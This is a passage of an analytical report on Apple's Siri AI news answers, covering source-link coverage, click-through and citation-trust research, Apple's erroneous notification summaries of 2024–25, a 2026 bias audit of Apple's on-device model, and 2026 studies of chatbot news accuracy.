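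Coverage was zero for the weekend's three top stories. GeekRadar also notes that neither linked page dealt with any of them. Coverage for the whole answer depends on whether Siri AI also mentioned the UN conference and the supply-chain figures lower down, which is unclear from Scire's short account.

| If the weekend answer | Stories | Link coverage | Links that support something in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
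| mentioned both lesser items | 5 | 2 of 5 (40 per cent) | 2 of 2 |
| mentioned neither | 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The first row applies if each page supports what Siri AI wrote about it. Both links then supported the answer, but on items few people would have asked about. In the second case, the links were unrelated to the answer. Either way, a reader who wanted to check the bank seizure had no page to open, so a test of news answers should report coverage of the main stories separately.

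### Limits of the test

One journalist, Scire, asked three questions on one day and presented the results as a short addition to a news item, not as a study. The post does not specify the device, the exact wording of the questions or whether Scire repeated them. Repetition matters because Siri AI can be inconsistent. MacStories found that some questions failed when spoken but worked when typed a few seconds later, though it was using an early test version. Siri AI was still in beta when Scire tested it.

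All three questions were broad. To answer a request for the day's news, the assistant has to choose the stories, summarise several at once and find a page for each. A narrower question, such as "Why did regulators seize United Fidelity Bank?", gives the search one event to look for and may lead straight to an article. The test reflects a realistic use, since people do ask assistants for the headlines, but its results cannot be extended to narrower questions.

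The timing limits what the test can show about the agreements. Partners' reporting may have been entering the system gradually, and there are no comparable answers from the week before, so the agreements could have made the links better or worse. Apple's public list of partners is also incomplete, so The Boston Globe or one of the television stations may have an agreement that Apple has not announced.

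### The results beside Apple's wording

A few answers cannot show how often Siri AI leaves out a source, but a single omission would contradict a claim that it never does. Apple says that responses include "links to the sources referenced to generate the answer". Whether the weekend answer contradicts this depends on how one reads Apple's sentence.

Apple's sentence could mean that an answer links to all of its sources, or only to some of them. Siri AI could not have learned about a weekend bank seizure from its training, so it presumably used a page that reported the event. Its answer linked to no such page, so on the strict reading Apple's sentence was untrue of that answer. On the loose reading, the sentence was true if Siri AI made any use of the two pages it linked to. But the loose reading gives readers little to rely on, because the statement they want to check may not have a link.

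A display fault could also be responsible. Siri AI may have recorded its sources correctly but failed to show them, as with the empty popups that MacStories saw in the summer. If so, Apple could fix the problem without changing how Siri AI searches or writes, but until then readers can't use the missing sources.

Apple also says the links let users explore topics "directly on the publisher's platform". The Boston links led to publishers' homepages, not to pages about the topics in the answer. The Yahoo link led to a specific article, so readers could check the reporting, but they would read it on Yahoo instead of a USA Today Co. site. A publisher that hoped the agreement would bring it readers might object to that.

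Some coverage claimed more for the links than Apple did. The headline of iMore's *Siri AI’s news partnerships include AP and BBC* (2026) refers to "links to the original reporting". Apple mentions only the sources Siri AI referenced, which can include a roundup of other people's work, such as DailyAI's briefing. A link to a roundup may accurately show where the answer came from without taking the reader directly to the work of the journalist who established the facts.

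Nobody appears to have published a second test of Siri AI's news links by 5 December. GeekRadar analysed the Nieman Lab results a day after they were published but added no new Siri AI answers, and iMore wrote that it would have to wait and see how much the partnerships improve Siri AI. Apple does not appear to have replied publicly to the results. Scire mentions an unanswered request for comment in the passage about payments to publishers, but does not say whether the request covered the links.

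## Whether readers open source links

A source link lets readers check an answer and can send them to the publisher, but only if they open it. Opening a link may also do only one of these. The Boston links in Scire's test led to homepages, so opening them would have given three newsrooms a visit without confirming anything in the answer.

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often people open Siri AI's links. The nearest evidence comes from Google's search pages and other companies' chatbots.

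### Clicks on Google's AI summaries

In 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries, with links to sources, at the top of many search pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined what 900 US adults did when they saw one. The participants had agreed to install an app that recorded the addresses of the pages they visited, so the study did not rely on their memories. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18 per cent produced a summary.

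| What the person did next | Pages with a summary | Pages without |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Opened a link in the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to some other site | about 65% | about 69% |

(The last row is what remains after subtracting the others.)

The 1 per cent figure is approximate. Pew's researchers repeated the searches in April to see what each page contained, and some summaries may have changed by then. They recorded only the first three links in each summary, so they would have missed clicks on any later ones. They also credited the summary with clicks on links that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, which could have inflated the figure. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, but it would have to be many times higher for opening a source to be common.

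The drop from 15 to 8 per cent is harder to interpret, because Google doesn't add summaries at random. They appeared for 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8 per cent of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a newspaper's name wants to visit its site, while someone who asks a question may need only a sentence, so part of the difference would probably exist without any summaries.

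These results apply only loosely to Siri AI. A Google user can ignore the summary's sources and choose from the ordinary results below it. Siri AI's users have no such list, which could make them more likely to open a source. But Siri AI may read its answer aloud to someone who is not looking at the screen, and some of its links appear only after a swipe or in a popup. News was also a small part of Pew's study, with about 5 per cent of the summaries linking to news websites. The study therefore gives good reason to expect that most Siri AI users will not open a source, but it doesn't show how often they will.

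### Visits from chatbots to news sites

Publishers can see the visits that arrive through links. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) uses figures from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025, but chatbots still accounted for less than 1 per cent of the page views that publishers received from other sites and services. Over the same period, page views from Google Search fell by 34 per cent. According to Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated*, news sites receive more page views from AI services than other kinds of site do, but the fewest per article, an average of 4.8.

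A small share of traffic could mean that few chatbot users click on links, or that few people ask chatbots about the news. The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, has survey data on both. In its *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas says that 10 per cent of people in its international survey had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up three percentage points in a year. In the 27 markets where the survey asked about clicking, about 4 per cent of people said they always or often clicked through from chatbots to news sources, compared with 19 per cent for search engines and 17 per cent for social media.

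The 4 per cent is a share of everyone surveyed, including the large majority who don't get news from chatbots. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts it next to a figure for "active users", which makes it look as if only one chatbot user in 25 regularly clicked. Dividing the 4 per cent by the 10 per cent who get news from chatbots weekly suggests that up to two in five of those users often click through. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover different sets of countries.

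Two in five is much higher than Pew's 1 per cent, but Pew counted visits to search pages, while the Reuters Institute asked people about their habits. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a week and opens two pages might reasonably answer "often". People also misremember what they do, or give the answer that sounds more responsible, as Ross Arguedas points out.

The people in the survey may also differ from Siri AI's users. Ross Arguedas describes chatbot news users as unusually interested in news, partly because they have to open a chatbot and type a question. Asking Siri AI takes less effort, so it may attract people who care less about the news and are less inclined to read a full article.

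Digiday reports more recent figures from two companies that monitor AI traffic. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, found that click-through rates from AI services had fallen by the end of 2025, even for sites with AI licensing agreements. A publisher that signs with Apple therefore can't assume that a licence will bring it readers. But DataDome, which detects automated visitors to websites, found that people using ChatGPT clicked through to websites 17 per cent more in the second quarter of 2026. ChatGPT's program for fetching live pages made 6 per cent fewer visits than in the first quarter. If both changes cover the same months, clicks per fetched page rose by about a quarter (1.17 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 1.24). These figures describe only ChatGPT, which supplied more than 80 per cent of the AI referrals DataDome counted and which people mostly use by typing.

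### Why Siri AI's referrals may be hard to count

By 5 December, neither Apple nor any named partner appeared to have published referral figures for Siri AI. The partnerships were five days old, but the assistant had been in wide release for almost three months and was already linking to news sites.

Publishers may have trouble recognising visits from Siri AI's links. A browser often tells a website which page or service a visitor came from, and traffic software uses that information to sort visits by source. Many visits from apps, emails and private messages arrive without it. Chartbeat calls these visits "dark social", and its *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) puts them at 10 per cent of traffic in January 2026, up from about 7 per cent in 2024. If Siri AI's links don't identify their source, visits from them will fall into this group, along with visits from links in text messages.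 A traffic report that doesn't list Siri AI would then be no evidence that its users ignore the links.

Even a publisher that could identify every such visit would know only half of the rate:

click-through rate = answers in which the user opened a link ÷ answers that showed a link

The publisher can count visits from source links, but Apple would have to supply the number of answers needed to calculate a click-through rate. A useful rate would also separate typed questions from spoken ones. If half the answers went to people who couldn't tap a link because they were driving or wearing earphones, an overall rate of 2 per cent could mean 4 per cent among those who could.

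### How citations affect trust

Links can influence readers who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested this with 303 people recruited online. Each participant typed ten questions of their choice into a website, which returned ChatGPT's answers cut to at most three sentences. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

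The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers. Some participants saw citations to real search results for the text of the answer, while others saw web addresses left over from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about mortgages. Holding the mouse over a number revealed the address.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. They trusted answers more when the citations were relevant, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

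Participants looked at the address of a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10 per cent. This is a generous measure of checking, since seeing an address takes less effort than opening and reading the page. When participants looked at random citations, they rated their trust in the answers at 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So irrelevant citations seem to have raised trust mainly among people who didn't look at them. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because participants chose when to check, and people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it.

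The main result is also less certain than it looks. The analysis treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, but they came from 303 people who each gave about ten, so one trusting person can raise ten ratings at once. The "relevant" citations were pages that a search engine matched to the finished answer, and the researchers did not test whether each page supported it.

The most relevant finding for Siri AI is that one citation increased trust as much as five did. An assistant that links one story in a five-story roundup may gain as much trust as one that links all five, even though readers can check far less of its answer. Seeing the two links in Scire's weekend answer, even without opening them, might have led a user to take its unlinked report of a bank seizure more seriously.

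This effect should be weaker when Siri AI answers aloud, because a listener sees no links. Hearing "according to the BBC" might raise trust in a similar way, but Ding and colleagues did not test spoken answers or publishers' names.

### What publishers stand to gain and lose

If few people open links, a publisher has good reason to prefer payment that doesn't depend on clicks, such as the payment by use that The Information reported. A newspaper could then earn money when a driver hears its reporting but never visits its site. PYMNTS's *Apple Discusses Paying Publishers to Improve Siri* (2026) says payment by use could also show publishers how often an AI service relies on their work, which traffic figures can't show.

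Publishers also want to be present where people ask questions. In the Reuters Institute survey, the youngest adults, whom publishers have struggled to reach, are the most likely to use chatbots for news. About four in ten users ask chatbots follow-up questions about the news, and Ross Arguedas doubts that publishers can easily match such personalised answers on their own sites. CNN gave a more defensive reason, saying the agreement fits its strategy of protecting its intellectual property, according to a Deadline report cited in Thesis9's *Why Is Apple Paying News Publishers for Siri AI?* (2026).

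The main argument against giving news answers with source links is that readers who get a good answer don't need to visit the source. Online publishers have made this complaint about Google's summaries, and Pew Research Center's figures are consistent with it, though they can't show how many clicks were lost because of the summaries. Publishers' total traffic has held up better than their search traffic. Weekly page views across the publishers Chartbeat measures fell by 6 per cent between 2024 and 2025, which Axios calls normal for a year with fewer elections.

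Whether a publisher comes out ahead depends on how many visits it loses. Compared with a world without Siri AI's news answers, it gains money if

payment per use > share of uses that replace a visit × income per visit

If a visit earns a newspaper 3 cents and one use in ten replaces a visit, Apple would have to pay more than 0.3 cents per use for the newspaper to earn more than it loses. If half of all uses replaced a visit, Apple would have to pay more than 1.5 cents per use. None of these numbers is public for any partner.

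But if a publisher refuses Apple's offer, Siri AI can still answer most questions about a major event from someone else's report, and the publisher loses the visit without being paid. Each publisher may therefore have reason to sign even if publishers as a group would be better off refusing. Refusing makes more sense for a publisher with exclusive reporting, because Siri AI would have fewer substitutes. A news agency such as the Associated Press has less to lose either way, since it sells its reporting mainly to other organisations.

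Small publishers are in the weakest position. Axios reports that their search traffic has fallen most steeply, and Thesis9 warns that payment by use could favour large general-news brands over smaller or specialist titles. A local paper that reports one important story a month may lose valuable visits when Siri AI summarises it, and earn very little from a pool that pays by volume.

India Today reported that partners can leave the agreement if it does not work for them financially, though Thesis9, which relayed the report, could not confirm it. To decide whether to leave, a publisher would have to compare Apple's payments with the visits it had lost, but its traffic figures do not count people who got their answer from Siri AI and never visited.

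## Errors in Apple's news notification summaries since 2024

Publishers that let Apple use their reporting risk losing visits, and readers may also blame them for Apple's mistakes. The second risk became clear with notification summaries, an Apple Intelligence feature that condenses several alerts from one app into a single line. In late 2024 and early 2025, the feature turned accurate alerts from the BBC, The New York Times and other publishers into false headlines. Apple switched it off for news apps in January 2025, brought it back with warnings later that year, and still offers it in iOS 27.

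### How the summaries work

Apple Intelligence can replace several alerts from a news app on a locked iPhone with a one-line summary. A small language model on the phone writes the summary from the alerts, each about as long as a headline, and not from the articles themselves. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, understood the model to be Apple's own, with 3 billion parameters.

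Each summary appears under the icon of the app that sent the alerts. In 2024 only a small symbol showed that Apple's software had written it. A reader who saw "Netanyahu arrested" beside the New York Times logo would naturally think that the newspaper had reported an arrest. Such false attribution, crediting a publisher with a statement it never made, misleads readers about both the event and the newspaper's reporting.

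Publishers could not check the summaries before readers saw them. BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* explains that each phone writes its own summary from whichever alerts have arrived, so most people's summaries are probably unique. If a publisher sends ten alerts in a day and a phone condenses any three of them, there are 120 possible combinations. Editors would usually learn of a false summary only when somebody sent them a screenshot.

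### How a true alert became a false headline

In December 2024, US police arrested Luigi Mangione over the killing of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The BBC sent an alert that began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court" and added that Mangione was fighting extradition to New York. Apple's summary read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", which was false. BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* shows the two texts together.

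The summary cut the 19-word alert to four words. In the alert, "CEO" identifies the victim and "suspect" gives Mangione's part in the story. Without those words, little remains except Mangione's name and a shooting, which is probably why the model made him both the shooter and the victim. This explanation is unconfirmed because Apple has not described what went wrong.

The same line also covered stories about Syria and South Korea, which the BBC said it summarised accurately. Joining stories leaves fewer words for each and creates more opportunities for error. Suppose each story has a 2 per cent chance of coming out false, independently of the others. The chance that a line about three stories contains at least one falsehood is then

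1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06, or about 6 per cent.

The 2 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody appears to have published the real rate.

Cutting words can reverse a headline's meaning even when the model adds nothing. The Telegraph's "Blow to Starmer as supermarket giant backs farmers over inheritance tax raid" became "Starmer backs farmers over inheritance tax raid". Every word of the summary comes from the headline, in the original order, but it omits the supermarket, so the prime minister appears to oppose his own government's tax. A program that only checked whether a summary's words appeared in the source would have missed the error.

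### The documented cases

The Telegraph example comes from a Sky News report of 14 January 2025, carried by Classic FM (2025). The report also describes errors in summaries of Sky's own alerts. The table lists the main cases.

| Date | App | Apple's summary | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2024 | The New York Times | "Netanyahu arrested" | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest |
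| Between 11 and 14 December 2024 | BBC News | "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | Mangione had an outburst outside court |
| 3 January 2025 | BBC News | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" | Littler had won the semi-final of the darts tournament and had yet to play the final |
| 3 January 2025 | BBC Sport | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | The story seems to have been about João Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player; Nadal is Spanish |
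| Reported 14 January 2025 | Sky News | Jess Phillips, a UK minister, called for a new inquiry into grooming gangs | Phillips said there could be one if victims asked for it |
| Reported 14 January 2025 | Sky News | Gisèle Pelicot "defended her convictions" | Pelicot, a rape victim, explained why she went to court; the convictions were her attackers' |
| Reported 14 January 2025 | The Telegraph | "Starmer backs farmers over inheritance tax raid" | A supermarket company backed the farmers |

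The evidence is strongest for the BBC and Sky News cases, because those organisations knew the wording of their own alerts. The evidence for the Netanyahu case is a screenshot posted online by Ken Schwencke, a journalist at the investigative website ProPublica. The BBC could not verify it independently, and The New York Times declined to comment. Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025) confirms the date of the two sports summaries.

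Most of these errors came from omitting a qualification in the original statement. A warrant permits an arrest but doesn't mean that one has happened, a semi-final is not a final, and Phillips had included the condition "if victims ask for one". The Nadal summary instead named the wrong person. The name may have come from elsewhere in the BBC's alerts, or the model may have supplied a more famous player's name from its training. The summary also kept the word "Brazilian", which misstated Nadal's nationality.

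One summary declared Littler champion, while another that day, the one with the Nadal error, correctly reported that he would face Michael van Gerwen in the final. Two people with BBC apps could therefore receive contradictory accounts of the same tournament, both apparently from the BBC.

A summary can also be accurate but leave out the news. Sky News reported that a prison officer filmed having sex with a prisoner had been jailed. Apple's summary mentioned only the filming, which was the old part of the story.

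These cases became known through complaints and screenshots, so they cannot show how common the errors were. Users could report a bad summary to Apple, but the BBC noted that Apple had not disclosed how many reports it received.

### Complaints and Apple's first reply

Apple released the feature in the UK on 11 December 2024, according to Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature*. Within days the BBC had asked Apple to fix the problem with the Mangione summary. Apple declined to comment to BBC journalists.

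Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, went further. By 19 December it was urging Apple to remove the feature, MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024) reported. It objected to the technology as well as to this mistake. In a statement quoted in Silicon Republic's *Reporters Without Borders calls for halt to Apple Intelligence news feature* (2024), it said "AIs are probability machines" and judged them too immature to produce reliable information for the public. If that is right, better engineering might make false headlines rarer without making the feature acceptable.

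Apple first replied formally on 6 January 2025, more than three weeks after the BBC's complaint and three days after the sports errors. It said that Apple Intelligence was in beta, that it was using feedback from users to improve the features, and that the summaries were optional. It promised an update "in the coming weeks" to make clearer when its software had written the text. 9to5Mac's *Apple promises software update to address Apple Intelligence notification summary complaints* prints the statement.

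Apple's defence that the summaries were a beta feature is reasonable towards users, who can turn them off, but weaker towards publishers. The BBC had not chosen to take part in the test, and only the phone's owner could turn the summaries off. Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of The Guardian, complained that Apple was using the news "as a kind of test product" when trust in news was already low.

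The promised label would have shown readers that Apple, not the BBC, had written "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship", but not that the statement was false. Vincent Berthier of Reporters Without Borders said the label "just transfers the responsibility to users", who would have to check the news for themselves.

The National Union of Journalists, which represents journalists in the UK and Ireland, also wanted Apple to remove the feature. MLex's *Apple must remove AI news feature over misinformation, UK journalists' union says* (2025) summarises the union's statement of 8 January, which said the errors misinformed the public and harmed journalism. Prolific North's *NUJ backs BBC over Apple Intelligence 'fake news' summaries* quotes the union's general secretary, Laura Davison, calling on Apple to "act swiftly". When Sky News then raised its own cases, Apple responded with a link to a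 BBC article about the promised label.

### Suspension and return

On 17 January 2025, the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported that Apple was withdrawing the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Apple made the change first in test versions of iOS 18.3 and released the finished update later that month. The last error before the decision involved The Washington Post, and the paper's technology columnist, Geoffrey A. Fowler, had publicised it.

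Apple called the suspension temporary and said it was working on improvements. Summaries continued for other apps, including messaging, but now appeared in italics to set them apart from ordinary alerts. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* lists three more changes: a clearer beta label, a warning about mistakes, and a way to turn summaries off from the lock screen.

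The BBC welcomed the decision and said it looked forward to working with Apple "constructively on next steps". The journalists' union asked in InPublishing for closer scrutiny of the feature if Apple developed it further. Berthier said Apple should not bring it back until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. No language model could meet that standard at the time. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, told the BBC that companies had no systematic way to guarantee that a model would never invent things, apart from human oversight. Apple could not have an editor read every summary, because each phone produced its own.

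MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reported that the summaries returned for news apps on 22 July 2025, in the fourth test version of iOS 26. After updating, users could choose which categories of app to include. Only the news and entertainment category carried a warning, printed in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* said the warning did not bode well for a feature that depends on accuracy. The instruction also undermines the purpose of a summary, since a reader who verifies each one saves no time.

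News summaries also gained the subtitle "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", which 9to5Mac noted did not appear for other kinds of app. A prompt in the notification list asked users whether to keep receiving summaries from each news app. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* expected the news summaries to be on by default, but AppleInsider and 9to5Mac described setup screens that asked the user to choose.

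It was less clear whether the summaries had improved. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* found examples from the test version that ranged from funny to confusing. About a month after the final version of iOS 26 came out in September 2025, 9to5Mac wrote in *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* that it had seen no reports of new false headlines, and that Apple had said little about what it had changed. The lack of reports is encouraging but weak evidence, because the new warnings may have led some people to turn the summaries off, and publishers are less likely to complain about a mistake that carries Apple's name.

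In August 2026, MacRumors wrote that Apple had removed the news summaries for more than a year, but the final releases of iOS 18.3 and iOS 26 were only about eight months apart. For beta users, the gap was six months.

iOS 27 still has the feature. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* tells users to turn on "Summarize Notifications" and then choose which notifications to include, with a separate control for each app. The instructions have no special advice about news and do not mention the red warning, though it may still appear on the phone.

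### An audit of Apple's model in 2026

No audit appears to have measured how often Apple's news summaries are false. The closest work is *On-Device Foundational Biases*, published on 12 February 2026 by AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms. It tested the small model that runs on Apple's devices for social bias, and some of its tests also show how readily the model adds information that isn't in the source.

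The researchers reached the model through the tools Apple gives to app developers. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes the experiments in more detail:

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 200 invented news stories in four versions, each summarised ten times | Summaries mentioned ethnicity for 53% of white protagonists, 64% of Black, 86% of Hispanic and 89% of Asian |
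| First names | 200 real BBC headlines | Summaries kept 80% of women's first names and 69% of men's |
| Ambiguous pronouns | More than 70,000 texts about two people with different jobs | 77% of summaries assigned the pronoun to one person; about two-thirds of those choices followed gender stereotypes |
| Other ambiguous descriptions | 900 texts about two people | 15% of summaries invented a connection; 72% of those followed stereotypes |

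The first two tests concern emphasis. A summary that mentions one person's ethnicity but omits another's can be accurate about both people, but this pattern may mislead readers over time.

The last two tests are closer to the false headlines. In one text, one of two clients had tested positive for something, but it was unclear which. The model wrote that it was the gay client. The Nadal summary likewise attached a statement to the wrong person. In the test of 900 texts, about 135 summaries (15 per cent) contained an invented connection, and about 97 of those matched a stereotype. If the model had picked one of the two people at random, about half would have matched.

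The researchers gave the same texts to Gemma3-1B, a Google model about a third the size of Apple's, and it invented a connection in 6 per cent of cases. Small size alone therefore doesn't explain Apple's result, and a company could reduce this kind of error without moving the work to a server.

These percentages are not error rates for news alerts, because the researchers wrote the ambiguous texts to expose the problem. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender biases* stresses this limitation. Most headlines, by contrast, name the person they are about. The notification feature may also give the model different instructions than the researchers did. Apple announced new on-device models four months after the audit, so the audit's figures may not hold for iOS 27.

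### What is different about a Siri AI answer

Apple's *iPhone User Guide* calls Siri AI a "conversational AI assistant". Siri AI's news answers differ from notification summaries in several ways that affect how likely they are to contain errors.

| | Notification summary | Siri AI news answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | A few alerts, each about a headline long | Text from web pages, including partners' reporting |
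| Model | A small model on the device | Probably a larger model on a server |
| Who appears to be speaking | The news app | Siri |
| Links | None, but the original alerts remain on the phone | Usually some, though not for every story |
| Did the user ask? | No | Yes |

The longer source text removes the most obvious cause of the old errors. An article about Mangione's court appearance says repeatedly that Mangione is a suspect and that someone else died. A model given that article would have to contradict most of it to write "shoots himself". The same is true of the errors about the Netanyahu warrant and the supermarket. But this helps only if Siri AI uses the article. An answer written from a homepage, as Siri AI's answer about Boston may have been, is based on little more text than a notification summary is.

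A larger model should also make fewer mistakes of grammar and identity, though Apple has given no figures.

False attribution is less likely with Siri AI because its answers appear under its own name, without a news app's icon. But Siri AI can still write "according to the BBC" before a sentence that the BBC never published, or attach a BBC link to it. Ding and colleagues found that even irrelevant citations made people trust an answer more, so a misplaced link could give a false statement some of the credibility that the icon used to give it.

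Source links let users check Siri AI's answers. Users could also check the notification summaries by opening the group and reading the original alerts, but this did not prevent the complaints, because readers have no reason to check a headline that seems right.

Unlike a false notification, which reaches people who were only checking the time, a false answer reaches one person who wanted to know and can ask a follow-up question. But the question itself can lead to a mistake. For example, if someone had asked on the afternoon of 3 January 2025 whether Luke Littler had won the darts, the newest detailed reports would have described his semi-final win the night before. An assistant could have wrongly answered "yes" from an accurate, full-length article. The right answer was that Littler had won the semi-final and would play the final that evening.

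Siri AI still has to shorten and combine reports. Answering a request for the day's headlines is much like writing a notification summary, with more room for each story. If each story again has a 2 per cent chance of being summarised falsely, an answer about five stories has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one falsehood (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096). Better sources and a better model would lower the 2 per cent, but a longer roundup would still be more likely to contain a falsehood than a shorter one.

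Three of the publishers whose alerts Apple's software misreported, the BBC, The Washington Post and The Telegraph, are among the partners Apple named in November 2026. The New York Times and Sky News are not, though Apple's list is incomplete. The BBC's decision is the most striking because it had complained repeatedly and later led the research on AI assistants described in the European Broadcasting Union's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). Its agreement with Apple covers a different feature, so it does not mean that the BBC now considers Apple's summaries reliable. The BBC may have judged that Siri AI would report the news with or without its help.

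Being a partner might at least get the BBC a faster reply from Apple than in the winter of 2024–25, when it waited more than three weeks. Apple has not said how a publisher can report a false Siri AI answer that carries the publisher's name, or how quickly it would correct the answer.

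## What "accurate, up-to-date" means and how news answers measure up

Apple promises "accurate, up-to-date information from the web" but defines neither term. The promise is easier to test in five parts, because an answer can pass one and fail another. The table again uses the invented Eastmoor fire, where police lowered the death count from 12 to nine at 2 p.m. Each answer is one Siri AI might give at 3 p.m.

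| Part | What a tester asks | An answer that fails | What it still gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Are the facts right, on the best evidence at the time? | "Twelve people died", from the national site's story | It matches its source |
| Faithfulness | Do the sources say this? | "Police suspect arson", when they do but no source says so | It is true |
| Exact quotation | Did this person say these words? | The mayor called the fire "a terrible tragedy", when the mayor's words were "a dreadful loss" | The meaning is close |
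| Latest version | Does the answer use the newest version of the story? | "Police said this morning that 12 people had died" | It is true and matches its source |
| Context | Would the answer mislead someone who knew nothing else? | "Three people whom police had listed as dead are alive", with no mention of the nine who died | It is true, current and matches its source |

"Up-to-date" refers to the latest version, and "accurate" covers at least truth and exact quotation. Apple's wording does not clearly cover context or faithfulness to the source. Publishers care about both, because an answer that credits them with a claim they never reported can damage their reputation even if the claim is true.

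### Studies from 2026

No published study appears to have tested Siri AI's news answers. The available evidence is about other companies' assistants, which use different models and search systems.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots that could search the web on stories the BBC had published the same day. For 14 days in February 2026, a language model wrote 25 questions a day from each of six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The 2,100 questions each had five possible answers and covered details such as a figure, a name or a place.

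Four of the six models answered more than 90 per cent of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 95.6 per cent, and Grok 4 was close behind with 95.0 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.7 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 90.4 per cent. GPT-5 scored 85.0 per cent, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0. All six did worst in Hindi.

Multiple choice makes the task easier. When the researchers repeated one day's test in April without the five answer options, average accuracy fell from 87 per cent to about 71. People don't supply answer options when they ask Siri AI about the news, so the lower figure is the better guide to everyday use. However, the marking was strict. One BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources said 10 to 12 per cent. A chatbot that accurately reported the English-language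 figure got no credit.

The chatbots did much worse when the question contained a mistake. The researchers changed one detail in each of 100 questions, for example by crediting a figure to the wrong organisation, and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". The accuracy of the four chatbots they tested fell from 88–96 per cent to 19–70 per cent, with GPT-5 scoring lowest and Grok 4 highest. Someone who asks Siri AI about a half-remembered headline could easily make this kind of mistake.

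A test from August was more encouraging. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, based their questions on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) shows that the test was small, with 30 questions put to six chatbots and four search engines. Asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot caught the falsehood.

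The two results may differ because well-known propaganda attracts published corrections, which a chatbot can find. Nobody had published corrections of the details that Suzgun and colleagues invented. The chatbots in the August test may also have been newer.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) looked at whole answers instead of single facts. In May 2026, it put 3,135 questions and requests, mainly about politics, to four assistants with web search. An AI judge split each answer into separate claims and checked them. Another judge scored the cited sources from 0 to 100.

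| Assistant | Answers with at least one false claim | Average share of an answer's claims that were false | Claims per answer | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 8.9% | 0.85% | 13.9 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 3.07% | 11.5 | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 4.30% | 17.0 | 81.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 3.62% | 19.0 | 73.7 |

The true error rates may be lower, because the judge sometimes rejected claims that human experts accepted. The experts often disagreed with each other too, mostly about how strictly to read a claim. One borderline answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained.

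Answer length also affects these results. Grok's claims were false less often than Claude's, but Grok made more claims per answer, so more of its answers contained a false one. Siri AI's short replies could therefore do well on this measure even if its individual claims were no more reliable, though short replies also leave less room for context.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, focused on whether answers stay right over time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and checked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. The second mistake is a failure of context, which Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one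 common failure*, also describes in chatbots that get their facts right.

### The 2025 studies

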